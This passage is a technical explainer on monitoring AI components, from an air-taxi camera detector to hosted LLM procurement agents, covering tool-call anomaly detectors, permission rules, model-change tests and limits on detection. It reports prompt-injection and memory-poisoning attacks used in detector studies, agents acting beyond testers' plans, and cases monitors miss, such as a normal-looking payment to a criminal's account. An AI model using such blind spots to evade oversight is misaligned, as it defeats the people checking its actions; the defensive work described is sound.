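3. Filter out the new component's mistakes, retrain the detector if normal outputs have changed, and recalibrate the threshold on separate runs.
4. Repeat the fault tests, including the types of fault held back from development.
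5. Calculate the remaining hazard for the new component and monitor together, and compare it with the old figure.

The first comparison should cover individual people as well as averages. Suppose the old version detects 9,700 of 10,000 simulated people and the new one detects 9,800. The new version might detect 250 people the old one missed but miss 150 the old one detected. If most of those 150 are crouching, the update has introduced a weakness that the average does not show. Adelard recommends repeating the hazard analysis when tests reveal new errors.

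If the anomaly detector uses only the camera images, step 2 will show no change. The component may still make different mistakes, so the operator needs step 4 to find out how many of them the monitor catches.

If the operator stores the simulated frames, it doesn't have to render them again. At 1 megabyte each, the 1,152,000 frames need about 1.2 terabytes. The operator can also run the new version on its recordings of real piloted landings, because the person detector had no influence on those flights. An integrator that buys a steering component can't rely on old recordings and has to rerun the whole simulation, because a new version may steer differently, which changes what the camera sees next.

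Delaying an update can also be dangerous if it fixes a serious fault. In that case, the operator could suspend landings in the affected conditions until it has finished the tests.

### What to put in the contract

The operator can follow this procedure only if it controls when updates take effect. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to keep a register of approved model versions and to test each new version before using it. It also suggests including audit rights and continuity requirements in contracts. To put that advice into practice, the air-taxi operator could ask for three terms:

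- **Version pinning:** The supplier keeps the approved version unchanged and available for an agreed period, such as five years. This should cover image processing and the scaling of confidence scores as well as the learned weights.
- **Notice of changes:** The supplier announces each change at least 90 days ahead, describes it, and lists the errors it is known to fix or introduce.
- **A test copy:** The supplier provides the new version at the start of the notice period, with permission to run it as often as the tests require.

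Pinning can also leave a known security flaw in place, so the contract should require the supplier to report flaws in older versions and, where possible, fix them without retraining the model.

Before installing an approved version, the operator can compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the checksum of the version it tested. This works for a file on the operator's own computer, but not for a hosted model that the supplier can change without notice.

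### Learning from field data

The monitor can become outdated even if the component stays the same. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, as they would if the operator repainted its pads. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes. This could happen if a new rule allowed landings while people stood behind a painted line.

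Retraining the anomaly detector on field data could reduce false alarms after such changes. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, propose a way to select the data automatically. If the detector raises an alarm while a self-driving car is behaving well, their software stores the image as a likely false alarm and later uses it for retraining. As signs of good behaviour, they tried low uncertainty in the driving network and a position within 1.5 metres of the road's centre.

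In a test on a simulated track with a variational autoencoder, retraining reduced false alarms from 65 to 1 in normal conditions and from 143 to 13 in light rain. The detector caught both driving failures that occurred in the rain, before and after retraining, but two failures are far too few to show that it hadn't become less sensitive.

A buyer would select the images less successfully. The uncertainty measure, which identified at least 94 per cent of the false alarms, required access to the network's internals. Using the car's position avoided this requirement but identified fewer than half of them.

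The landing pad example has no equivalent of the car's position on the road. A safe landing on an empty pad doesn't show that the component would have found someone standing there, so the operator would need people to review the recordings before using them.

Retraining only the detector can also remove a useful warning, because the detector may learn to accept a scene that the component still gets wrong. Aslam and colleagues avoided this in their car park tests by retraining the perception model, which a buyer can't do.

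Stocco and Tonella warn that if the main system behaves reasonably on an abnormal input, retraining may make the detector less sensitive to similar inputs. Slow deterioration is especially dangerous because each month's recordings look much like the last. Suppose a scratched lens loses 1 per cent of its sharpness every week, and the detector raises an alarm when sharpness falls 10 per cent below its training average. With fixed training data, the alarm would come in week 11. If the operator retrained the detector every four weeks on the latest four weeks' images, sharpness would never be more than about 6 per cent below the average, so there would be no alarm even after a year, when the lens would have lost 41 per cent of its sharpness.

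Adelard's report for ONR would allow AI components to keep learning in service only where any future behaviour is tolerable. A monitor that protects people on a landing pad doesn't meet that condition. The operator should retrain the monitor offline and repeat the fault tests before installing each new version. The operator should also keep the original detector running for comparison, and regularly photograph a printed test chart from a fixed distance. If the photographs of the chart became less sharp, that would suggest a camera fault, even if the retrained detector had come to accept blurred images of the pad.

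## Hosted language models and agents as components

A company that uses a hosted language model cannot keep a copy of the version it tested, as the air-taxi operator could with its person detector. The model runs on its supplier's computers, and the company sends it text over a network. A model that can act through software tools, such as a purchasing database, is called an agent. Each request it makes to a tool is a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments, such as a supplier and a price.

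The operator could divide landings by height, surface and sun angle, but nobody can list the factors that describe every request a person might type. A request can also have several equally good replies that share hardly any words, so an unusual reply isn't necessarily wrong. Tool calls are easier to compare because they use a fixed list of tools and named arguments.

The company sees the text and the tool calls. Some suppliers also return the probability the model gave to each token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). Other information, including an agent's instructions and reasoning, may be confidential. The detector in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is therefore designed to need only the logs of a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every call.

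The model can also change without notice. Suppliers often offer a fixed version, but they may still change the software and hardware that run it, or adjust the model after someone finds a way around its safeguards, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains.

### Normal records from simulated users

Suppose a company builds a procurement agent that buys things for its staff. It can make a simulated nominal set in five steps:

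1. Write several hundred purchase requests with different items, prices and deadlines, and note the correct order for each.
2. Have another language model play the employee, so that someone can answer the agent's questions.
3. Connect the agent to copies of the real tools, so that it can't spend any money.
4. Run each request several times, because the agent may take a different route each time, and record every call with its arguments.
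5. Compare the resulting orders with the correct ones, and set aside the runs that went wrong.

Simulated employees may be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models behaved more uniformly and cooperatively. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. A real employee might change the quantity halfway through, making the agent check the budget twice. A detector trained only on cooperative employees could raise an alarm at the second check.

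The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the agent's measured performance. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate changed by nearly 9 percentage points when the researchers changed only the version of the user model. The procurement company should use several models for the simulated user and add some recordings of real staff.

The simulated employee also shouldn't judge whether a run was successful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. The researchers also made a simulated user favour one agent in its feedback, and none of the three evaluation suites they tested detected the bias. Comparing the order in the database with the correct one avoids relying on the simulated employee's judgement.

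### Scoring a procurement record

Suppose the company keeps 1,000 successful runs, and the agent's calls follow four sequences. A simple detector counts how often each call follows another. It estimates the probability of call b after call a as

P(b | a) = (n(a, b) + 1) / (n(a) + 6)

where n(a, b) is the number of times b followed a, and n(a) is the number of times anything did. The agent has five tools and can also stop, which makes six possible next steps. Adding 1 to each count prevents an unseen step from having a probability of zero. The anomaly score adds up how surprising each step was:

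s = −Σ ln P(next step | current step)

| Normal sequence | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look up item, check budget, order | 500 | 0.7 |
| Look up item, check budget, get quotes, order | 300 | 1.2 |
| Look up item, check budget, get quotes, get approval, order | 150 | 1.9 |
| Look up item, check budget, get approval, order | 50 | 3.0 |

In a new record, the agent looks up an item, gets quotes and places the order. In the simulations, it never went straight from the lookup to the quotes, so that step has a probability of 1/1,006 and adds 6.9 to the score. The total is 7.3, so if calibration on separate runs gives a threshold of 3.0, the monitor raises an alarm, and an engineer can see that the agent skipped the budget check.

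This kind of model is called a Markov chain, and *ProbGuard* (2025) also builds one from counts of an agent's past behaviour. The simplest version predicts an agent's next state from the latest one alone. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), this version was correct 75.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6 per cent with the last two states and 83.6 per cent with the last three. Using more past states requires more data, since five tools can form 125 different sequences of three calls.

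If the company has very few runs, it could look for essential steps instead. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes a method that needs only 2 to 10 correct runs, merges them into one graph and extracts the steps that every route passes through. For the procurement agent, these are the lookup, the budget check and the order. The new record would fail because it has no budget check.

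Neither method detects an order that follows the usual sequence but sends the payment to a criminal's bank account. That record would score 0.7, as low as the most common normal sequence. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with a detector for information leaks from an agent's memory. The detector used only operation types, so it flagged every harmless session in which the agent recalled a stored fact before sending an email. The leaks and the harmless emails differed only in the recipient's address.

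The company therefore has to check the arguments too. It could compare the bank account with the supplier's file, or use the difference between the quoted and ordered prices as a residual.

### Detectors trained on normal agent records

Liu and colleagues tested their detector on a procurement agent much like this one. They generated 1,300 normal records by giving the agent written requests. The detector learns from such records the order in which the agent usually uses its tools, and divides each record into short units of work. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as which division handles which kind of item. The detector checks a new record against the usual order first, then against the conditions.

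The researchers also created all 300 abnormal records, using improper requests and manipulated tool responses. In 150 of them the calls came in an unfamiliar order, while the other 150 had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a request for a supplier audit that went to the equipment division. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, the detector caught all of the first group and 130 of the second. The precision and recall imply about 18 false alarms in 300 normal records, or 6 per cent.

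These results depended heavily on the language model inside the detector. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the detector caught only 64 of the 150 records with a familiar order, and its false-alarm rate was about 22 per cent. TraceAegis also reports a trial on a company's vulnerability-finding agent, where the detector caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences planted by the company's own testers, but it gives no false-alarm rate for that trial.

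In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) monitored applications in which several agents work together, such as a trip planner. They simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained autoencoders on the logs. One autoencoder used measurements such as running time and token count, another used the agents' text, and a third combined the two. The table shows the combined autoencoder's results when the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

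| Failure | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in a user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% |

The web page led the agents to follow links over and over, which made those runs easy to recognise. The planted information changed what the agents read without producing such an obvious pattern, and the combined detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than abnormal ones. The text-only autoencoder did better, detecting 71 per cent of the abnormal runs with 28 per cent false alarms.

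The researchers again caused the failures themselves, with attacks or with questions chosen to provoke mistakes. This study still comes closer to the complete procedure than the studies of cameras and vehicles, because GPT-4o mini is a hosted model whose training data customers can't see. Solomon and colleagues simulated normal use, trained a detector on the records and tested it. But they chose the alarm threshold using examples of the failures, which a company with only normal records wouldn't have. They also didn't test the monitor with a fallback in real service.

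The choice of test data can produce a very low false-alarm rate. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) reports a rate below 1 per cent for a detector that turns each run into a graph and measures its distance from normal graphs. The normal training runs came from one collection and the abnormal runs from others. The detector may therefore have learned partly to tell the collections apart, just as a classifier can separate rendered images from photographs without being able to detect faults.

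Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show how serious this problem can be in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained five detectors on both normal and attacked records from a synthetic collection, which gave the detectors more information than normal records alone would have. None did better than chance on records from a different collection. The synthetic records contained many traces of how a program had written them. One was the text "2026", which appeared in 74 per cent of the normal training runs but only 5 per cent of the attacked ones. The procurement company could create such traces by accident, for example by starting every scripted request with the same greeting.

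New tools also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that reads call sequences, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. For a version trained with some names hidden at random, the rate stayed between 5.3 and 7.0 per cent as the researchers hid more of the names. The procurement company should use this kind of training if it expects to add or rename tools.

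Most published tests also contain far more attacks than a company would see. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations and found that abnormal cases made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. If 2 per cent of procurement runs were abnormal, about 24 per cent of the alarms from Liu and colleagues' detector would be correct, compared with about 6 per cent for the combined detector from Solomon and colleagues.

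Before installing a ready-made detector, a company can measure the detector's false-alarm rate on its own simulated nominal set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests detectors that look for malicious instructions in text. One detector flagged only 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages but 30 per cent of harmless tool outputs, and would have stopped 69 per cent of the agent's tasks. A buyer who saw only the supplier's figures for ordinary text would not have known this.

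### Checking whether the model has changed

A detector trained on one model's records may not suit the model that replaces it. In the study of memory leaks, the false-alarm rate depended on which model ran the agent, because some models were more likely than others to look up stored facts before sending an email. The company therefore needs to know when the supplier has changed the model, but it can't check by comparing checksums because it doesn't have the model file.

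It can compare outputs instead. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test for this, as the air-taxi operator did to compare simulated and field recordings. The company stores a set of replies when it trains the detector, and later collects a new set with the same prompts and settings. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = K(old, old) + K(new, new) − 2K(old, new)

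Here K is the average similarity between pairs of replies, such as the share of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two old replies match at 60 per cent of positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new reply match at 50 per cent. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the model hadn't changed, MMD² would be close to zero.

To test whether chance could explain the 0.2, the company mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the measure, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give a value of at least 0.2, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

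A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applies this method to models that a supplier has quantised, meaning that it stores their weights with less precision to save money. For the smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is the power of a test that ignores the replies and raises an alarm at random 5 per cent of the time.

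The number of samples needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the procurement agent asks for quotes in 80 per cent of runs of a standard task. To detect a change in that share with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the company needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs before the change and the same number after it, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new shares.

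| New share of runs with quotes | Runs needed each time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |

A company that ran this test every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing the daily false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would cut that to about one every three years, but would require just over twice as many runs.

Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests the test needs. If the model's reply begins with "yes" or "no", the company can read the probability of "yes" directly instead of estimating it from thousands of replies. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the company has to average them over several requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that the method can detect a single step of additional training, but only some suppliers provide the probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs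 with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, but it requires full access to a reference copy of the model, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. Different serving software can alter the replies of the same model, which causes a false alarm for someone checking whether a supplier has secretly substituted a cheaper one. The procurement company has less reason to care which change occurred, because either could alter what its agent buys. After an alarm, it should repeat its simulated tasks and fault tests as it would for an announced update. The old version may no longer be available, so people may have to approve every order until the tests are finished.

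### Fixed permissions

The company can prevent many bad orders without a model of normal behaviour. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against written rules before the call takes effect. The rules can allow or forbid a tool and limit its arguments, and they can change as a task proceeds. For the procurement agent, they might be:

- The order tool accepts only approved suppliers and the bank accounts in their files.
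- The order tool stays locked until the agent has checked the budget.
- An order above £5,000 needs an approval number.
- The agent can't send emails or open web pages.

These rules would stop both the order without a budget check and the payment to a criminal. They need no training data. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result, so engineers can test them like ordinary software. They still apply if the supplier changes the model.

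These rules are difficult to write. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them. For a general assistant, only the user knows what the task requires, and the user may know nothing about security. A procurement agent has a narrower job, so its developers can decide on the rules in advance. In Progent, a language model can also draft and update the rules, but someone has to check that they don't allow too much.

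Good behaviour in simulations doesn't justify leaving out such limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that acted in ways their testers hadn't planned for.

Rules can't catch every mistake. If an employee asks for 4 keyboards and the agent orders 40 from an approved supplier for £1,000, the order breaks none of the four rules. A detector that examines quantities might flag it. The company could hold flagged orders until someone has reviewed them, which is a much less disruptive fallback than breaking off a landing.

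The rules also leave fewer abnormal orders for the detector to find, so a larger share of its alarms will be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are abnormal and the rules stop 15 of them. Suppose also that the detector catches 87 per cent of the remaining five, as Liu and colleagues' detector did for records with a familiar order, and wrongly flags 6 per cent of normal orders. Staff would then review about 63 orders to find four abnormal ones.

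## Abnormal behaviour the simulations never covered

The payment to a criminal's bank account got the same score as the most ordinary purchase, and simulating more purchases wouldn't have changed that. Two results show how far this problem extends, and both hold for every anomaly detector, regardless of its design or how much nominal data it has.

### Two limits on any detector

Let P be the distribution of nominal observations and Q the distribution of one kind of abnormal observation. An observation can be a single frame, an output or the complete record of an approach. Every detector divides the possible observations into a set A, for which it raises an alarm, and a set B, which it accepts. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), and its detection rate is Q(A).

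The detection rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between nominal and abnormal behaviour:

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

The bound follows from the definition of TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of observations. A is one such set, so Q(A) − P(A) is at most TV(P, Q). If nominal and abnormal observations have the same distribution, the distance is 0 and the detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

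The second result applies to any detector that accepts at least one observation. If Q gives probability 1 to an observation b in the accepted set B, then every abnormal observation is b, and the detection rate is zero. Lowering the threshold makes B smaller, but such a Q exists unless the detector rejects everything.

A detector that scores single frames can miss a frozen camera. If the camera keeps sending one sharp picture of an empty landing pad while someone walks onto it, the detector accepts the picture every time. The operator can add a rule against identical frames, but the detector would still accept a replayed recording of an earlier landing, because its frames change as they should.

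### How much overlapping scores cost

Suppose nominal scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1 without changing the standard deviation. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent requires a threshold of 2.58. That is 1.58 standard deviations above the abnormal mean, so only about 6 per cent of abnormal scores exceed it.

The distance between the two distributions is

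TV = 2Φ(1/2) − 1 = 0.38

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from N(0, 1) is below z. The ceiling on the detection rate is therefore about 39 per cent. No other rule that uses this score can close the gap between 6 and 39 per cent. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best test raises alarms where Q is largest relative to P. Here that ratio rises with the score, so a simple threshold is already the best rule. The detector reaches the ceiling only if the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, where it catches 69 per cent of the faults but stops 31 per cent of normal landings.

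Larger faults are much easier to catch at the same false-alarm rate:

| Mean score during the fault | Faults caught | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 2 | 28% | 69% |
| 3 | 66% | 87% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% |

Combining frames can also help, because ten frames together may differ from nominal behaviour more clearly than one does. If the ten scores were independent, averaging them would raise the detection rate for the smallest fault from 6 to 72 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, the rate would be only 6.3 per cent, because the extra frames would contain little new information.

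### Why nominal data can't define the abnormal

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result that holds at every threshold. A detector reduces each observation to a single score, and many different observations can share that score. An abnormal distribution can therefore differ from the nominal one and still produce the same distribution of scores, in which case the detector does no better than guessing.

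Suppose, for example, that a fault mirrors every camera frame from left to right, so the component puts each person on the wrong side of the pad. Mirroring doesn't change an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy or proportion of pixels on edges. A monitor that used only those four properties, as the image monitor in the German flight tests did, couldn't detect the fault at any threshold.

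Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers have to state which abnormal distributions matter. A score designed for one fault can be the best possible at detecting it, but another score will be better at detecting something else.

Detectors that flag observations with low estimated probability density can fail badly, even though they appear to avoid the choice. Models trained on pictures of clothing have assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fitted models, since nobody would expect to draw a digit from the true distribution of clothing pictures.

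Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the difficulty would remain even if the model were perfect, because a density depends on how the engineer records the data. For an invertible change of scale z = f(x), the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose the density of box widths is 0.04 at 10 pixels and 0.02 at 40 pixels, so the wider box looks more unusual. If the engineer records the logarithm of the width instead, each new density is the old one times the width. The densities become 0.4 and 0.8, so the narrower box now looks more unusual, even though the boxes are the same and the new scale loses no information.

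Fixing the false-alarm rate doesn't determine which scores to reject either. For scores from N(0, 1), a detector could reject the highest 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent at each end, or the 5 per cent closest to zero. All three rules give the same false-alarm rate. An engineer can choose between them only by assuming something about faults, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating that assumption. For the landing pad, the assumption can come from the hazard analysis. The operator measures sharpness because blur makes the component miss people, rather than because blurred frames are rare.

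### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. They call it learnable if a single algorithm, given enough nominal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of nominal and abnormal distributions that the assumptions allow.

If the assumptions allow every pair of nominal and abnormal distributions, detection isn't learnable with any useful family of detectors, because nominal and abnormal observations may overlap. Without overlap, detection with a fully connected neural network is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

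A grey image with a million pixels and 256 levels per pixel has 256 to the power of a million possible versions, a finite number but far too many for anyone to collect enough examples to benefit from that. The procurement agent is a more realistic case. If it made three calls per purchase, each to one of its five tools, there would be 125 possible sequences. A detector could store every sequence found in 1,000 nominal runs and flag all others. On average, it would wrongly flag at most about 5 per cent of new nominal runs, and it would catch every abnormal run whose sequence never occurs in normal use.

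Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the abnormal ones clearly differ from the nominal ones in both content and style. They don't expect any one algorithm to work everywhere, and recommend different ones for different situations.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that an algorithm must eventually succeed, but the number of examples it needs doesn't have to be known in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between nominal and abnormal observations doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. Detection becomes learnable if every abnormal observation lies more than a fixed distance τ from every nominal one.

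The simplest detector, which measures the distance to the nearest stored record, shows why. With a threshold of τ, it never accepts an abnormal observation, because every stored record is nominal and so lies more than τ from it. Adding records fills the nominal region and makes false alarms rarer, but filling it can take a very large number of records. If each signal's nominal range is ten times τ, one signal needs about 10 records, four signals need about 10,000, and 20 signals need about 10²⁰.

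The operator would also have to know that no fault produces observations closer than τ. Nominal simulations can't establish this, because it is a claim about faults. Both sets of theorems assume that the nominal examples come from the same distribution as the detector's inputs in service, but simulated examples may not.

### Wrong outputs that look ordinary

The detector outputs no boxes when it misses a person on the landing pad and when the pad is empty, so a monitor that receives only those outputs will stop the same proportion of landings in both cases. If it raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of empty pads, it will protect one missed person in 200.

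A monitor that also receives the camera image could in principle tell the two cases apart, because one image contains a person. But it would have to find the person, which is the task the operator bought the component to do. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which had the same weakness because it accepted every familiar image that the network got wrong.

The problem also affects components that don't use cameras. A speech component might transcribe "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen milligrams", and a maintenance component might predict that a pump will last 40 days when it will last four. Either wrong answer would be ordinary on another occasion. Adelard distinguishes an AI component's faults from their symptoms, or observable signs, and warns that some faults, such as an output that is wrong but highly plausible, have no symptoms.

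A confidence score is useful here only if the component is unsure when it is wrong. *Out of Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors of this type test whether a prediction is unconfident, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Where the answers to these two questions differ, the detector makes errors that tuning cannot remove. If the component is 95 per cent confident that an image of a mannequin shows a person, its confidence score gives the monitor no sign of a problem.

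### Factors missing from the simulator

The air-taxi operator left rain out of its simulations because it doesn't land in rain. But a pad stays wet after the rain stops, and puddles reflect the sky. Suppose 10 per cent of landings are on wet pads and half of those raise an alarm, even though the component handles them correctly. At 100 landings a day, the operator would get more than five false alarms a day instead of one every two days.

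The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the simulator omits a factor. From directly above, someone under an umbrella looks like a coloured disc about 1 metre across. If the simulator has no umbrellas, the operator won't discover that the component ignores them. From 50 metres, the disc covers about 20 × 20 pixels, the same as the forgotten toolbox, which raised the autoencoder's score for the whole frame by only 2 per cent. The rest of the image is sharp and well lit, so the monitor is likely to accept it.

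The same fault can raise an alarm one day and go undetected on another. Hodge and colleagues mention a program that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. On a mild day, the sensor reports 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a monitor that reads this as Celsius raises an alarm. On a cold day, the sensor reports 41, which the monitor accepts as hot weather although the true temperature is 5 degrees Celsius. Hodge and colleagues also list camera mountings that wear and start to vibrate. An operator who thinks only about weather, surfaces and people could easily overlook both faults.

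Neither another million simulated frames nor better graphics would add puddles or umbrellas to the simulation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cautions that a photo-realistic image isn't necessarily realistic. The limit on the miss rate from 300 successful fault tests doesn't cover puddles or umbrellas.

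If a trigger appears in none of the simulated scenes, the nominal set contains no record of how the component responds to it, so the component can pass every test and still fail when the trigger occurs. The trigger may be a rare coincidence or something a person planted during training.

### Defects recorded as normal

If the operator records the component's outputs, it may also record its defects. Suppose a share c of the calibration approaches contains a particular defect, and the monitor raises an alarm on a proportion d of them. Those alarms alone affect c × d of the calibration approaches, but the threshold allows alarms on only a proportion α. Therefore

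d ≤ α / c

If 4 per cent of the approaches have a defect and the false-alarm target is 0.5 per cent, the monitor can catch at most 12.5 per cent of the defective approaches. If filtering removes nine tenths of them, their share falls to about 0.4 per cent and the calibration no longer limits how many the monitor can catch, though it might still miss the defect.

Filtering removes only the mistakes that the operator's definition covers. Suppose the operator sets the minimum visible area at half a person. The component then passes even if it misses everyone standing behind an awning with only their legs visible. These frames stay in the nominal set, and the anomaly detector learns to treat visible legs without a bounding box as normal.

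### Physical rules and second sensors

Physical rules can catch some of these failures without any nominal data. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes nearly 7 seconds to walk from the middle of a pad to an edge 10 metres away. If the box around someone in the middle vanishes within a second, the component has almost certainly lost the person. The rule works when the pad is wet or the person is carrying an umbrella, and it still works if the component often lost people during the simulations.

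A check based on physical laws can't help if the component fails to detect a person on the landing pad, because an empty pad is physically possible. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs to an AI component from monitors that check whether the whole system meets stated conditions. The second kind could enforce a rule that the aircraft must not descend onto a person, but only if it has some way to detect the person.

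A second sensor can provide that information. It is the most direct remedy for a plausible wrong output, because a laser scanner may distinguish an empty pad from an occupied one even when the camera component returns the same answer for both. In terms of the first result, the scanner increases the distance between P and Q. It can also cover defects in the recordings and factors missing from the simulator, such as umbrellas.

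The benefit depends on whether the two sensors miss the same people. The operator's scanner looks for anything taller than 30 centimetres, and someone lying flat may be lower than that. The camera component also gives people who are lying down less confidence. In this invented example, each system misses about 2 per cent of people overall:

| Posture | Share of people | Camera component misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
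|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 99% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.015% |
| Lying down | 1% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.56% |

If the operator multiplied the two overall rates, it would expect both systems to miss 0.04 per cent of people. The true figure is about 14 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from one posture. Someone who has collapsed on the pad is also the least able to get out of the way. A thermal camera could detect them at most times, except when the sun has heated the pad to about the temperature of their clothes.

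Bensalem and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety calculations. A perception component's average error rate is enough only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If failures may occur together, engineers need to estimate the risk of error for each input.

### Narrower envelopes and varied detectors

The operator can deal with some conditions missing from the simulations by not flying in them. For example, it could use a rain gauge to ban landings after rain until a pad has had time to dry. In the example above, this would rule out 10 per cent of landings but bring false alarms on the rest back to 0.5 per cent. It would also avoid most umbrellas, though not those people carry for shade.

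This works only for conditions that someone has thought of and can measure. It also does nothing about the holes that Hodge and colleagues describe, which are inputs inside the operating domain that the component should handle but doesn't. Adelard considers going further and allowing only inputs on which tests have shown the component to be right. That would remove much of the reason for buying an AI component, which is that it can handle untested inputs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a monitor that lets no input through makes the system safe but useless.

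Using several different detectors requires no new sensor and excludes no landings, and it can help when each detector picks up a difference that the others miss. But if all the detectors receive the same observation, their combined decision is still one alarm set A, so the first result limits it as it would limit a single detector. For example, even ten detectors can't distinguish a missed person from an empty pad if they read only the component's outputs.

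Detectors can look more varied than they are. *CORE* (2026) describes four published methods that use a classifier's output. One takes the highest probability, another takes the largest raw score, a third combines all the raw scores, and the fourth rescales the scores and slightly alters the input. These methods suit buyers because they need no training data, but all four can miss an abnormal input that produces a confident output. Detectors that use different signals can still miss the same abnormal behaviour if the operator trained them all on the same simulations, because none of them was trained on data that included a wet pad.

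Adding detectors under a fixed false-alarm allowance makes each one less sensitive, even when their false alarms never coincide. Suppose the operator divides its 0.5 per cent allowance equally among three detectors, and only one of them responds to the small fault that raises scores by 1. That detector's threshold has to rise from 2.58 to 2.93, and its detection rate falls from about 6 per cent to about 3 per cent. The operator should therefore choose each detector to cover a particular gap, and test them all on the same faults to see whether they miss the same ones.

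### How far to rely on a partial monitor

After reviewing the difficulties, Adelard concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon to detect out-of-distribution errors". It recommends making the AI more robust instead, and thoroughly examining the consequences of such errors in the hazard analysis. An integrator working alone can follow only the second recommendation, because it can't retrain a sealed component.

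Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for guarding components that nobody can fully trust. They propose layers of protection in which simpler systems monitor more complex ones, ending with conventionally engineered guards. Engineers developed a similar approach for using off-the-shelf software in critical systems. A guard that has to perceive its surroundings may itself need AI, so they also propose using different sensors and methods to reduce the trust placed in any one of them.

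The two positions are compatible, because a monitor can reduce risk even if it isn't reliable enough for the safety argument to depend on it. Suppose that in a million landings the component would miss someone on the pad 20 times. Eight of those misses come with blur or another visible sign, and the monitor catches 70 per cent of them. The other 12 look ordinary, and it catches 0.5 per cent. The monitor then prevents between five and six of the 20 accidents, which is worthwhile. But an operator who measured the 70 per cent in fault tests and applied it to all 20 misses would expect six accidents to remain, when the actual number would be about 14.

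The operator can avoid this mistake by claiming a reduction only for the faults it has tested and assuming that the monitor catches nothing else. The operator would then have to make the remaining 12 cases acceptable by other means, such as a fence around the pad or a second sensor.

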